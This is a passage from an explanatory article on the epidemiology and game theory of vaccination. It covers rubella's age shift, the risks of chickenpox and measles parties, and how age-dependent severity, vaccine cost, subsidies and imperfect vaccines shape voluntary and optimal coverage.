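The title of Frey's paper overstates its results, since harm doubled at R0 = 7. Frey argues that such cases are unlikely because they require high contagion, high birth rates and a well-connected population to persist for decades. When Frey included the expected fall in birth rates, the coverage needed to avoid a long-term increase dropped from 60% to 50%. Without a vaccine, the same fall in birth rates made congenital rubella more common because, like vaccination, it postponed infection.

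Harm also varies widely around these averages from year to year. With R0 = 5 and 60% coverage, average harm was the same as without vaccination, but outbreaks were fewer and larger. Annual harm was between 0 and 8.2 per 1,000 births in 95% of years, compared with 0.3 to 4.7 without the vaccine. A country could go years with almost no cases and then have an epidemic like the Greek one.

### What rubella programmes do about it

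A country can avoid the age shift by vaccinating only adolescent girls. This protects them before they are likely to become pregnant and hardly affects the spread of rubella among younger children. But because rubella keeps circulating, women who miss the vaccine remain at risk. Most countries instead vaccinate all young children and try to reach high coverage.

The coverage needed depends on the setting. Ferrari, Vynnycky and Winter, in *Modelling to inform rubella vaccine introduction*, give a threshold of 55% for the United Kingdom. The World Health Organization was more cautious in 2000, recommending the vaccine for countries that could reach at least 80% coverage. Early models behind this advice treated all values of R0 between 5 and 12 as equally likely. Lambach and colleagues report that newer estimates are below 5 in most places outside Europe, and typically between 2 and 3.

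The lower estimates weaken the case for waiting. A team that presented to Lambach and colleagues' committee estimated R0 for each Nigerian state at between 2.5 and 6.5. With routine vaccination alone, congenital rubella fell and stayed low in the southern states, but in the northern states, where R0 was higher and coverage lower, it fell at first and then rose after ten or more years. The coverage needed to avoid an increase ranged from 0% to 76%, so less than 80% would be enough in every state.

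Waiting to introduce the rubella vaccine also does harm. The 19 countries that had not introduced it by the end of 2023 had about 24,000 of the world's 32,000 cases of congenital rubella in 2019. According to *Estimated Current and Future Congenital Rubella Syndrome Incidence with and Without Rubella Vaccine Introduction*, these countries would have 1.03 million cases between 2025 and 2055 without the vaccine, but fewer than 60,000 if they introduced it with additional campaigns. The Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium found that introducing the vaccine produced a net reduction in cases over 30 years in every scenario. In September 2024, WHO's expert advisers recommended dropping the 80% coverage requirement.

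The additional campaigns matter because routine vaccination misses older children. Once the infection becomes rarer, children who haven't caught it may reach adulthood still susceptible. WHO therefore advises countries to vaccinate a wide range of ages, for example from nine months to 15 years, when they introduce rubella vaccine. South Africa added the vaccine to its routine schedule in 2024. Its immunisation advisory group, NAGI (2026), has since recommended a catch-up dose through the school health programme to prevent a rise in congenital rubella.

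Worldwide, congenital rubella has so far declined as vaccination coverage has risen. *Progress Toward Rubella and Congenital Rubella Syndrome Elimination* puts average coverage among one-year-olds at 39% in 2012 and 73% in 2024, and estimates that yearly congenital cases fell by more than 70%. What happened in Greece therefore seems not to be the usual result, although the case numbers come from models and the average combines countries with very different coverage.

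### Deliberate infection at a chosen age

If an infection grows more severe with age and most people eventually catch it, catching it early has an advantage. For this reason, some parents have held chickenpox parties, where they expose their children to a child who has the disease. Deliberate exposure is an alternative to vaccinating or leaving the timing of infection to chance.

In the simple model with R0 = 8 and nobody vaccinated, a child has a 72% chance of catching the disease before 15, a 16% chance of catching it later and a 12% chance of never catching it. With a severity ratio of 20, the expected cost of waiting is

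0.717 + 20 × 0.158 = 3.9,

measured in childhood infections. Deliberate exposure, if it works, costs exactly one. It is the better choice whenever the severity ratio is above about 1.8. Waiting wins below that because it leaves some chance of escaping the disease altogether.

When severity rises steeply enough with age, a population can also do best by spreading an infection more, so that people catch it young, when it is mild. Veterinary scientists call it endemic stability when a disease does less harm as it becomes more common. Chalub and colleagues' model shows how this can happen. With no vaccine, the share of adults who are infectious is highest when R0 is about 3.35. Above that value, a more contagious disease infects fewer adults, because more people have already had it as children.

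This may explain why early exposure made sense before there were vaccines. A vaccine gives a child the same protection without the illness, so exposure is better than vaccination only if the vaccine costs the family more than a childhood infection does. At the prices in the Taiwanese study of chickenpox, the doctor visits and lost work resulting from a chickenpox party would have cost nearly three times as much as the vaccine, not counting the child's discomfort or the risk of complications.

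Those complications are rare but hard to predict. CDC's *About Chickenpox* strongly advises against chickenpox parties, because parents cannot know how ill their child will become, and even healthy children sometimes die. *Over 3,000 children hospitalised with chickenpox in England in 2025* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports 3,037 hospital admissions among under-18s in the last year before England began routine vaccination. The average severity of a childhood infection therefore includes a few very bad outcomes.

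Exposure can also come too early. *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* describes a parent who asked on the British website Mumsnet whether five months was too young to expose a baby to chickenpox. Several people advised against it, and the parent concluded that the ideal age was between two and six. The timing is sensible, since babies under one have more complications than older children, but children infected between two and six still face some risk.

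The same reasoning is more dangerous for measles. Complications are more common in children under five and in adults, so some parents think it best for a child to catch measles at school age. *Why ‘measles parties’ are a terrible idea*, published in December 2026 by Gavi, the vaccine alliance, mentions reports of such parties in the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Germany and France. Measles can cause pneumonia, brain damage or death at any age, and can weaken a child's immunity to other infections they have already had. Vaccination is far safer than catching measles, even at school age, when the disease may be least dangerous.

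Jamrozik, in *How to hold an ethical pox party*, defends deliberate exposure on narrower grounds, comparing it with refusing the vaccine and waiting. A party carries an immediate risk but reduces later ones, while for some diseases the risk to an unvaccinated child who waits grows with time. Parents who know when their child was exposed can also keep the child home before the infection spreads to others. Jamrozik concludes that a party is morally no worse than opting out of vaccination. This argument mainly counts against waiting, since vaccination avoids both the risk of a party and the risk of waiting.

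Widespread vaccination also makes exposure harder to arrange. SBS's *Comment: If you get invited to a chickenpox party, decline* points out that parents may search for a long time to find a child with chickenpox. In the simple model, the average wait for infection grows from 10 years without vaccination to 70 years at 75% coverage, ignoring deaths. Children whose parents decline the vaccine and plan on an early infection may therefore grow up without catching chickenpox.

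## How severity and vaccine cost together set the two coverages

When an infection is more severe in adults, vaccination makes infections rarer but more severe on average, because people who are infected tend to be older. The private benefit of vaccination can therefore rise with coverage at first and fall later. The same vaccine cost can then lead to two stable Nash coverages, one of which may be higher than utilitarian coverage.

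The calculations below use the same simple population as before, with R0 = 8, an average life of 70 years and adulthood from age 15. The vaccine is perfect, a childhood infection costs 1 and an adult infection costs s. Unless stated otherwise, s is 10, which is within the range suggested by hospital admissions for chickenpox. The calculations compare long-run steady states, weight future and present costs equally, and assume that the infection dies out when coverage reaches 87.5%. The results illustrate the theory and are not estimates for any country.

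### How the private benefit changes with coverage

Writing x for R0 × (1 − p), an unvaccinated person's lifetime risk of infection is 1 − 1/x, and a share exp(−15x/70) of infections happen in adulthood. Every infection costs at least 1, and an adult infection costs s − 1 more. The expected infection cost of an unvaccinated person is therefore

L(p) = (1 − 1/x) × (1 + (s − 1) × exp(−15x/70)).

Because the vaccine is perfect, L(p) is also the private benefit of vaccination. The external effect of one more vaccination depends on how L(p) changes with coverage. If L(p) has slope L′(p), the extra vaccination saves other people

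−(1 − p) × L′(p),

since a share 1 − p of the population is unvaccinated and exposed to the change. A negative result means that others are worse off.

| Coverage | Lifetime risk if unvaccinated | Average cost of an infection | Private benefit, L(p) | Saving to other people from one more vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 2.62 | 2.29 | −2.10 |
| 25% | 83% | 3.49 | 2.91 | −2.08 |
| 50% | 75% | 4.82 | 3.61 | −1.25 |
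| 63% | 66% | 5.77 | 3.82 | about 0 |
| 75% | 50% | 6.86 | 3.43 | 2.18 |
| 80% | 37.5% | 7.39 | 2.77 | 3.80 |
| 85% | 17% | 7.96 | 1.33 | 6.33 |

Between 0% and 50% coverage, the lifetime risk of infection falls by a seventh, while the average cost of an infection rises by more than four fifths. The private benefit of vaccination therefore rises as other people vaccinate, peaking at 3.82 near 63% coverage. Beyond that point, the risk falls faster than the average cost rises, and the private benefit declines to zero at the elimination threshold.

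The first vaccination saves the family 2.29 but costs other people 2.10, so the population saves only 0.19. It prevents one infection in total, as it did when severity was the same at every age, but it also delays some of the remaining infections until adulthood. Near the threshold, almost all unvaccinated people escape infection, and one more vaccination saves the population about 8.3.

In the Bauch–Earn model, each vaccination gives other families less reason to vaccinate. That is also true here above 63% coverage. Below 63%, each vaccination gives other families more reason to vaccinate, which makes their decisions what economists call strategic complements.

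### Four ranges of vaccine cost

Families vaccinate when L(p) is greater than the vaccine cost, c. A planner compares the average cost per head, p × c + (1 − p) × L(p), at different coverages. The table gives the Nash and utilitarian coverages for six vaccine costs.

| Vaccine cost, c | Stable Nash coverage | Tipping coverage | Utilitarian coverage | Cost per head at Nash coverage | Cost per head at utilitarian coverage |
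|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7% | none | 87.5% | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 83.1% | none | 87.5% | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| 2.5 | 0% or 81.3% | 9% | 87.5% | 2.29 or 2.50 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0% or 78.7% | 28% | 0% | 2.29 or 3.00 | 2.29 |
| 3.5 | 0% or 74.2% | 46% | 0% | 2.29 or 3.50 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 0% | none | 0% | 2.29 | 2.29 |

If the vaccine cost c is below 2.29, vaccination is worthwhile for a family even when nobody else vaccinates. Coverage then rises until the private benefit has peaked and fallen back to c. The only Nash coverage is a little below the optimum, as in ordinary free riding.

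If c is between 2.29 and 2.62, the first family to consider the vaccine would decline it, so zero coverage is stable. A high coverage is also stable, because the private benefit is larger when many others have vaccinated. The optimum is still 87.5%, and both Nash coverages are below it.

When c is between 2.62 and 3.82, Nash coverage can exceed the utilitarian optimum, reversing the usual order. The optimum in this range is zero, but a population that already has high coverage will keep it. With c = 3, for example, each person's expected cost is 3.00 at 78.7% coverage and 2.29 if nobody vaccinates. No family can gain by declining at the higher coverage, because an unvaccinated child would face a fairly small risk of infection, mostly in adulthood, with an expected cost that is also 3.00.

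Above 3.82, the vaccine costs more than the private benefit at any coverage, and both Nash and utilitarian coverage are zero.

In the second range, the high Nash coverage can be worse for the population than no vaccination. With c = 2.5, it is 81.3%, which is much closer to the optimum than zero is, but the total cost is 2.50 per head, compared with 2.29 with no vaccination. Six more points of coverage would reduce the total cost, which falls below 2.29 only when coverage exceeds about 85.6%.

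For chickenpox, a vaccine cost of 3 would mean that vaccinating a child is as bad as the child having chickenpox three times. In the Taiwanese study, the vaccine's price was about a third of the cost of a case. If that were the whole vaccine cost, Nash coverage in this example would be about 87%, slightly below the optimum. With a perfect vaccine, a reversal would therefore require parents to perceive costs much larger than the price, for example because they seriously feared side effects.

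### Why the best coverage is all or nothing

In the table, utilitarian coverage jumps from 87.5% to zero without passing through anything in between. The reason is that each vaccination saves the population more than the one before. Adding the private benefit and the external effect, the infection cost that one more vaccination saves is

1 + (s − 1) × exp(−15x/70) × (1 − 15 × (x − 1)/70).

With s = 10, the saving from one more vaccination rises steadily from 0.19 at zero coverage to 8.26 at the threshold. If c = 2, early vaccinations cost more than they save, so total cost rises from 2.29 per head at zero coverage to about 2.82 at 46%. Further vaccinations save more than they cost, so total cost then falls, returning to its starting level at about 77% coverage and reaching 1.75 at the threshold.

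Because the worst results are in the middle, the planner only has to compare the two ends. Vaccinating up to the threshold costs 0.875 × c per head. Without vaccination, 87.5% of people catch the infection at an average cost of 2.62. Vaccination is therefore worthwhile if c is less than 2.62, the average cost of an infection before there was a vaccine. In general, the optimum is the elimination threshold if

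c < 1 + (s − 1) × exp(−15 × R0/70),

and zero if c is larger. When severity is the same at every age, s is 1 and this becomes the earlier rule that the vaccine must cost less than the disease.

Economists call this pattern increasing social returns. In the working paper *Optimal Vaccine Subsidies for Endemic and Epidemic Diseases*, Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues derived a condition under which vaccination against a new epidemic has this property, and pointed out that it favours concentrating a limited supply of vaccine in a few regions. Concentration is also better in the present example, though for a different reason. Suppose that two regions of equal size have no contact with each other, c is 2, and there is enough vaccine for 43.75% of all children. If the regions share it equally, the average cost is 2.81 per head. If one region gets all of it and reaches the threshold, the average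 is 2.02. Equal division is worse for both regions, because even the region without vaccine has a cost of only 2.29 per head when the other gets all of it.

### Tipping coverage and sudden collapse

With c = 3, families are indifferent at two coverages, 28% and 78.7%, but only the higher one is stable. If coverage rises from 78.7% to 80%, the private benefit drops to 2.77 and fewer families vaccinate. If coverage falls to 75%, the private benefit rises to 3.43 and more families vaccinate. Either way, coverage returns to 78.7%.

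The tipping coverage is 28%, because families' decisions move coverage away from it in either direction. At 25% the private benefit is 2.91, so families decline and coverage eventually falls to zero. At 30% it is 3.05, so families accept and coverage climbs to 78.7%. Chalub and colleagues prove for their two-age-group model that any Nash coverage between 0% and 100% is stable if the private benefit falls as coverage increases past that point, and unstable if the private benefit rises.

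Stable and unstable coverages therefore alternate. Balabanova and Duong (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination*, found the same alternation in a model where severity does not depend on age. Their model can have several equilibria because a sizeable group of people may change their behaviour together, and the group takes into account its own effect on the risk of infection. They also showed that as the vaccine cost changes, equilibria appear or vanish in pairs, one stable and one unstable.

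In the chickenpox-like example, such a pair vanishes at c = 3.82. If coverage starts at 83.1% at a vaccine cost of 2 and the cost then rises slowly, coverage falls to 78.7% at a cost of 3 and 74.2% at 3.5. It is still about 63% just below 3.82 but drops to zero at any higher cost, so a planner who watched only the gradual decline would have little warning.

Reversing the last small increase in cost would not bring coverage back. Once nobody vaccinates, the private benefit is 2.29, and families start again only if the cost falls below that. At costs between 2.29 and 3.82, coverage depends on the population's history as well as the current cost, an effect called hysteresis. *Social Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Driven by Vaccine Effectiveness and Beliefs* (2025) reports hysteresis in simulations where people on a grid imitate one another. Restoring high coverage required a lower vaccine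 cost than the one at which coverage had collapsed.

Other models also have two stable outcomes. In *Voluntary vaccination may not stop monkeypox outbreak*, some combinations of contagiousness and cost produce three Nash equilibria, of which only those with zero and the highest coverage are stable. *Stochastic games of parental vaccination decision making and bounded rationality* (2024) adds random variation to how parents judge the vaccine. Under some conditions, a population may end up with either full vaccination or complete rejection, and the probability of each depends partly on how many parents initially accepted the vaccine. Random variation harmed vaccination campaigns more when initial acceptance was low.

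Hysteresis matters for a new vaccine because coverage starts at zero. If c is 3 from the beginning, coverage stays at zero, which happens to be the population's optimum. Coverage can reach the excessive level of 78.7% only if something first pushes it past 28%. For example, the vaccine might once have been free or compulsory, or parents might have become more worried about side effects after vaccination was already common.

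### Why one more vaccination still helps at the high Nash coverage

It would be natural to think that when self-interest leads to too much vaccination, the last people to be vaccinated are harming everyone else. With a perfect vaccine, the opposite is true. If coverage rises slightly, the average cost per head changes at the rate

c − L(p) + (1 − p) × L′(p).

The first two terms are the cost of the extra vaccination and its private benefit, and the third is its effect on other people. At a Nash coverage where some families vaccinate and others decline, c equals L(p), so the first two terms cancel, leaving only the effect on other people. If the Nash coverage is stable, L(p) falls as coverage rises, so L′(p) is negative and total cost falls if a few more people vaccinate.

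With c = 3 and coverage at 78.7%, one more vaccination leaves the family that chooses it no better or worse off and saves other people 3.30. Raising coverage to the threshold of 87.5% would reduce the cost per head from 3.00 to 2.63, but it would be 2.29 if nobody vaccinated. A planner who made only small changes from 78.7% would therefore raise coverage to 87.5% and stop there, missing the lower cost at zero coverage.

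Xin and colleagues found the same kind of paradox in their single-outbreak model and called it "throwing good money after bad." In their model it is caused by infections that continue after an epidemic has peaked, rather than by the age shift that causes it here.

One more vaccination does harm other people at any coverage below 63%, but no stable Nash coverage lies there except zero, where nobody is vaccinating. (Breakthrough infection, the other harm that *Epidemiological game-theory dynamics of chickenpox vaccination in the USA and Israel* identifies, does not occur with a perfect vaccine.)

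There is a second reason why families' own choices do not lead to the coverage with the lower average cost. At a Nash coverage where families are indifferent, the average cost per person is c, as in the smallpox model. Vaccinated people bear a cost of c at any coverage, so the average can be lower only where the expected cost of going unvaccinated, L(p), is below c, and there families would decline the vaccine. This holds both below the Nash level and above it, where it produces free riding.

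Too much vaccination with a perfect vaccine is therefore a coordination problem. There must also be a lower stable coverage, which the population could reach if enough families stopped vaccinating together, but a single family would gain nothing by stopping alone.

Both arguments assume that everyone is free to choose. Suppose a fifth of the population cannot have the vaccine, because of weak immune systems or lack of access, and that c is 2.2. All other families vaccinate, because the private benefit is above 2.2 at every coverage from 0% to 80%. Their cost is 2.20, compared with the 2.29 they would expect if nobody were vaccinated. But the expected cost to those who cannot be vaccinated rises from 2.29 to 2.77. This loss outweighs the gain to everyone else, so the average cost per head rises slightly, to 2.31.

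In this case there is only one Nash coverage, and it is higher than the optimum. Self-interested families harm people who cannot avoid it, although one more vaccination at 80% coverage would still help if it were possible.

### How the ranges depend on severity and contagion

The severity ratio affects the private benefit and the optimum differently. The next table gives the threshold vaccine costs at which the population moves from one range to another. The usual order can reverse only when the third threshold is higher than the second.

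| R0 | Severity ratio, s | Zero coverage is stable if c is above | Optimum is zero if c is above | High Nash coverage disappears if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.51 | 1.72 | 2.07 |
| 8 | 10 | 2.29 | 2.62 | 3.82 |
| 8 | 20 | 3.87 | 4.42 | 7.35 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 3.82 |
| 12 | 10 | 1.55 | 1.69 | 3.82 |

For R0 = 8, the private benefit of vaccination at first rises with coverage if the severity ratio s is greater than about 1.5, but a reversal requires s to be at least 2.8. With s = 2, a narrow range of vaccine costs c gives two stable coverages, but as c rises, the high one disappears while the optimum is still 87.5%. If c is 1.1, for instance, nobody vaccinates, even though vaccinating up to the 87.5% threshold would lower total cost.

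Greater severity in adults makes a reversal possible over a wider range of vaccine costs, but it also raises the highest cost at which vaccination is worthwhile for the population. With s = 20, a vaccine cost of 3 produces ordinary free riding because the disease does so much harm without a vaccine, while with s = 10 the same cost can produce too much vaccination. So a higher severity ratio doesn't always make a reversal more likely at a given cost.

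L(p) depends on R0 and coverage only through x, so its peak is 3.82 for all three values of R0 in the table. The peak occurs at a higher coverage when R0 is larger. But when nobody vaccinates, a more contagious infection reaches more people in childhood, so the disease does less harm without a vaccine and the optimum switches to zero at a lower vaccine cost. The range of vaccine costs where a reversal is possible is about six times as wide at R0 = 12 as at R0 = 6.

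*Optimal vaccine subsidies for endemic diseases* (Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues, 2022) lists estimates of the basic reproduction number from England and Wales of 10 to 12 for chickenpox and 6 to 7 for rubella. Based on contagiousness alone, chickenpox is therefore more likely to show a reversal. The comparison is limited because rubella does most of its harm in pregnancy, which a single cost for all adult infections represents poorly.

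### The subsidy that corrects the margin

A subsidy lowers the vaccine cost that a family bears without changing the cost to the population, since somebody else pays the difference. With a subsidy of σ per vaccination, families are indifferent when

c − σ = L(p).

At an optimum between zero and the threshold, one more vaccination would have to cost the population exactly what it saves:

c = L(p) − (1 − p) × L′(p).

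The two conditions agree if

σ = −(1 − p) × L′(p),

which is the external effect. The right subsidy pays families for what their vaccination does for others. Where the external effect is a harm, σ is negative and the correction is a tax. Taxes and subsidies of this kind are called Pigouvian, after the economist Arthur Pigou.

*Vaccination Equilibrium* (Ma 2024) shows that one such instrument is enough to bring voluntary vaccination to the optimum, even if people differ in how much they gain from the vaccine and how much they dislike it. Ma assumes that the risk of infection falls as coverage rises and that the harm from an infection does not depend on coverage. The number of people who want the vaccine then always falls as coverage rises, so each price leads to exactly one coverage.

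Age-dependent severity upsets this in two ways. First, the condition for an optimum can hold at the worst coverage instead of the best. With s = 10 and c = 2, the cost of one more vaccination equals what it saves only at 46% coverage, where total cost is highest. The subsidy has to be set for the true optimum, which is the threshold. An unvaccinated person faces no risk there, so families will vaccinate only if the subsidy covers the whole vaccine cost. This would mean making the vaccine free and also compensating families for their time and for side effects.

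A smaller subsidy achieves most of the gain. With c = 2, a subsidy of 1.40 raises Nash coverage from 83.1% to 86.5% and lowers the cost per head from 2.00 to 1.81. This is three quarters of the possible saving. (The calculation ignores the cost of raising the money through taxes.)

The same cost can also lead to two different coverages. If families bear a cost of 2.5 after the subsidy, coverage may be either 0% or 81.3%, depending on where it started, so the amount of the subsidy is not enough to predict the result.

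Subsidies can also cause too much vaccination. If c is 3 and the government pays 1 of it, families bear a cost of 2, so coverage rises to 83.1% from any starting point. The cost per head, including the government's share, is then 2.83, compared with 2.29 without vaccination. Voluntary vaccination can also exceed the optimum in Ma's model, where people may pay less for the vaccine than it costs to provide. This kind of excess can occur without the age shift, though the shift can make it more costly.

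### When a temporary subsidy is enough

A temporary subsidy may permanently raise coverage in a population stuck at zero coverage. With c = 2.5, a subsidy slightly above 0.21 brings the cost to families below 2.29, and some begin to vaccinate. Once coverage passes the tipping coverage of 9%, the private benefit exceeds 2.5, so the subsidy can end and coverage will continue to rise to 81.3%. With c = 3, the subsidy would have to be at least 0.71 and last until coverage passed 28%.

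In an example from Chalub and colleagues, the vaccine is imperfect, coverage starts at 50%, and families who bear the full cost prefer not to vaccinate. If society pays a little over half of the vaccine cost, coverage rises to a high level. Society can then reduce its share to about 30% without lowering coverage. They present this as a way to satisfy both families and the population, since the final state costs society less than no vaccination.

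Counting every cost makes the conclusion less favourable. Chalub and colleagues count vaccine costs as social costs only when society pays them, which leaves out what families pay. The perfect-vaccine example counts both, and there a temporary subsidy can never lower total cost merely by moving a population from zero coverage to the high Nash coverage. Zero coverage is stable only if c is at least 2.29, the average cost per person at zero coverage, and everyone's expected cost at the high Nash coverage is c. With c = 2.5, the move raises the average from 2.29 to 2.50.

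To make the move worthwhile, the government would also need a permanent subsidy of more than about 1.44, enough to raise coverage above 85.6%. That subsidy would start raising coverage by itself, so the temporary one would be unnecessary.

A temporary subsidy makes more sense when parents overestimate the vaccine's risks. Suppose parents act as if c were 2.5 when it is really 1. Without a subsidy, coverage stays at zero and the expected cost per person is 2.29. After a temporary subsidy, coverage settles at 81.3% and the expected cost falls to 1.28. Better information would do more. If parents knew the true cost of the vaccine, coverage would rise to 85.7% and the expected cost would fall to 1.00. But a temporary subsidy may be easier to arrange than changing parents' beliefs, and it would still achieve most of the saving.

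### Time, discounting and elimination

Comparing steady states leaves out the harm done in moving from one to the other. With c = 3, the lower cost of the steady state without vaccination does not by itself justify stopping vaccination in a country with 78.7% coverage. In the model, one person in eight is susceptible at either coverage, but adults make up about 69% of susceptible people at 78.7% coverage, compared with 18% when nobody vaccinates. If vaccination stopped, infection would first spread through this older group, causing many severe cases before the country reached the new steady state.

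Goodkin-Gold and colleagues likewise analyse a steady state without discounting, to avoid calculating the path towards it. Leaving out discounting matters more when severity depends on age, because families pay for a vaccination at birth while an adult infection may be decades away. If people value costs 3% less for each year of delay, the private benefit in the example starts at 1.41 instead of 2.29 and peaks at 1.69 instead of 3.82. Adding up each person's costs with the same discounting shrinks the range of vaccine costs in which a reversal is possible from 2.62–3.82 to about 1.61–1.69. Families or governments that discount the future heavily would hardly ever face a reversal.

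The result also depends on whether elimination is possible. Much of the benefit of high coverage comes from the last few percentage points before the threshold, where each vaccination saves the most. If a country cannot get above 80%, vaccination lowers total cost only when c is below about 2.17, instead of 2.62. Infections brought in by travellers would have a similar effect, since unvaccinated people would still face some risk at the threshold and most of those infected would be adults. That remaining risk would also give families a reason to vaccinate beyond the point where they stop in the simple model.

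## What changes when the vaccine is imperfect

With a perfect vaccine, one more vaccination at a stable Nash coverage above zero always helps other people, but only because vaccinated people never catch the infection. Real vaccines sometimes fail, so vaccinated people also face an expected harm from infection, which depends on how many others vaccinate.

### How vaccines fail

A vaccine can be 80% effective in more than one way. *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* (Lee, Nande and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes all-or-nothing vaccines from leaky ones. At 80% effectiveness, an all-or-nothing vaccine would fully protect 80% of recipients and do nothing for the rest, while a leaky vaccine would cut every recipient's risk at each exposure by 80%. Protection can also wane, so a child who is immune at two is susceptible again at ten.

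The chickenpox vaccine can fail from the start or later. *A systematic approach for the identification of novel, serologically reactive recombinant Varicella-Zoster Virus (VZV) antigens* defines primary failure as the absence of any measurable immune response and secondary failure as a response that fades over time. According to *Impact of varicella vaccination on the epidemiology of herpes zoster*, the share of vaccinated people who have had a breakthrough infection rises with time since vaccination. That share would also rise with a leaky vaccine, which reduces the risk of infection at each exposure but doesn't eliminate it, even if protection never weakened, so the rise doesn't prove that protection wanes.

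Vaccine trials usually measure only the average reduction in cases. To tell an all-or-nothing vaccine from a leaky one, researchers would need to follow people for years and know when each was exposed. The type of vaccine can greatly affect how many people are infected. Lee and colleagues simulated an epidemic with R0 = 2.5, which infects 90% of the population if no one is vaccinated. When half the population received a 60% effective vaccine beforehand, the epidemic infected 50% of people if the vaccine was all-or-nothing and 63% if it was leaky.

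The elimination threshold for both types is a coverage of (1 − 1/R0)/e, where e is the efficacy. For R0 = 8 and a 90% effective vaccine, this is 97%. At the same R0, a vaccine with an efficacy below 87.5% cannot eliminate the infection even if everyone is vaccinated.

### Vaccines that do nothing for some people

All-or-nothing vaccines change the theory least. Such a vaccine protects a person completely with probability e and otherwise not at all, so its private benefit is e × L(p), where L(p) is again the expected infection cost of an unvaccinated person. Families therefore behave as if they had a perfect vaccine that cost c/e. It takes more vaccinations to reach the same level of immunity, because only a share e of them work.

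In the chickenpox-like example with R0 = 8 and a severity ratio of 10, a perfect vaccine with a cost of 3 had a high Nash coverage of 78.7%. A 90% effective vaccine with a cost of 2.7 leads to the same share of immune people at a coverage of 87.4%. At a stable coverage between 0% and 100%, one more vaccination still helps others, because vaccinated people's expected cost rises and falls in proportion to that of unvaccinated people.

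A less effective vaccine can therefore have higher uptake. Suppose that severity is the same at every age, R0 is 8 and a vaccination costs a tenth as much as an infection. Nash coverage is 86% with a perfect vaccine and 95% with a 90% effective one. Everyone gets vaccinated if efficacy is between about 12% and 86%, and nobody does if it is below 11%.

Wu, Fu and Wang (2011), in *Imperfect Vaccine Aggravates the Long-Standing Dilemma of Voluntary Vaccination*, found a similar overshoot, in which everyone vaccinates at intermediate efficacies if the infection is contagious enough. But in their model a more effective vaccine always protected more people, even when fewer took it. Sorensen (2023), in *The role of vaccine effectiveness on individual vaccination decisions and welfare*, also found that greater effectiveness can reduce uptake, because each vaccination does more to protect people who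 go without. High uptake is therefore a poor measure of how well a voluntary programme is working.

Universal uptake also removes the need for a subsidy. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues found that with an imperfect vaccine, the external effect that a subsidy would correct disappears for extremely contagious infections. An unvaccinated person would almost certainly be infected even if everyone else were vaccinated, so everyone buys the vaccine.

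### The effect on people who are already vaccinated

For vaccines in general, let V(p) be the expected infection cost of a vaccinated person. The private benefit is L(p) − V(p), and the average cost per head is

C(p) = p × (c + V(p)) + (1 − p) × L(p).

At a Nash coverage where families are indifferent, a small rise in coverage again changes the average cost only through its effect on other people:

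(1 − p) × L′(p) + p × V′(p).

The first term is the change in cost to the unvaccinated and the second is the change in cost to the vaccinated, each weighted by that group's share of the population. A positive sum means the last vaccination did net harm.

A Nash coverage of this kind is stable if the private benefit of vaccination falls as coverage rises. With a perfect vaccine, the benefit can fall only if unvaccinated people become safer. With an imperfect one, it can also fall because vaccinated people become less safe. At high coverage, vaccinated people make up most of the population, so even a small rise in the cost to each of them can increase the total cost, despite a larger gain to each of the few who are unvaccinated.

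Breakthrough infections can produce such a rise if wider coverage delays them to ages when they are more severe. Suppose that R0 is 8, people live 70 years on average, and an infection after the age of 15 costs twice as much as one in childhood. The vaccine protects half of its recipients for life and the other half until their fifth birthday. Once protection lapses, recipients keep enough immunity through childhood to make an infection harmless, but if infected as adults they become as ill as anyone else. The table gives costs as multiples of the cost of a childhood infection, with a vaccine cost of 0.68.

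| Coverage | Infection cost, unvaccinated | Infection cost, vaccinated | Private benefit | Average cost per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.03 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.033 |
| 16% | 1.04 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 1.030 |
| 40% | 1.06 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 1.035 |
| 70% | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1.053 |
| 90% | 1.07 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 1.071 |
| 100% | 1.06 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.080 |

As coverage rises, fewer children whose protection has lapsed catch a harmless infection, and more of them reach adulthood susceptible. The private benefit of vaccination falls across the whole range of coverage, so there is only one Nash coverage, about 90%, and it is stable. At that coverage, one more vaccination lowers the cost to unvaccinated people by about 0.006 and raises the cost to vaccinated people by about 0.100. Utilitarian coverage is about 16%, although the total cost there is barely lower than with no vaccination.

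With a perfect vaccine and free choice for everyone, too much vaccination was a coordination problem, and a planner making small changes from the high Nash coverage would have raised coverage. Here, with an imperfect vaccine, the planner would lower coverage step by step, and the correct Pigouvian instrument would be a tax on vaccination.

The harm can also occur at severity ratios well above 2. With a ratio of 10 and a vaccine cost of 1.5, coverage with the same vaccine is stable at both 0% and 100%. At 100%, the last vaccination lowers the cost to the family that chooses it by about 0.20 but raises the total cost to everyone else by about 0.38.

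This result depends on the vaccine being expensive compared with the disease. If a vaccination cost a third as much as a childhood infection, roughly the ratio of price to case cost in the Taiwanese study, everyone in the first example would vaccinate and the average cost would fall from 1.03 to 0.73. The result also depends on childhood breakthrough infections being much milder than adult ones. If breakthrough infections stayed mild for life, delaying them would do little harm.

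### A vaccine that protects some people only in childhood

Chalub and colleagues combine waning with age-dependent severity. Their population consists of juveniles and adults who are equally likely to catch and spread the infection. Childhood lasts 15 years on average and adulthood 70. R0 is 8, and a juvenile infection is 0.15 times as severe as an adult one, a severity ratio of about 6.7. The vaccine protects some recipients for life and the rest only until they become adults. They define efficacy as the fraction protected for life. The group with short-lived protection can also include children who miss a second dose.

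Their measure of private benefit is a risk index with three parts:

(chance of adult infection if unvaccinated) + 0.15 × (chance of childhood infection if unvaccinated) − (chance of adult infection if vaccinated).

The unit is the cost of one adult infection. With an efficacy of 60%, their formulas give these values:

| Coverage | Childhood infection, unvaccinated | Adult infection, unvaccinated | Adult infection, vaccinated | Private benefit |
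|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 37% | 34% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 46% | 43% | 32% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 26% | 46% | 25% | 0.25 |

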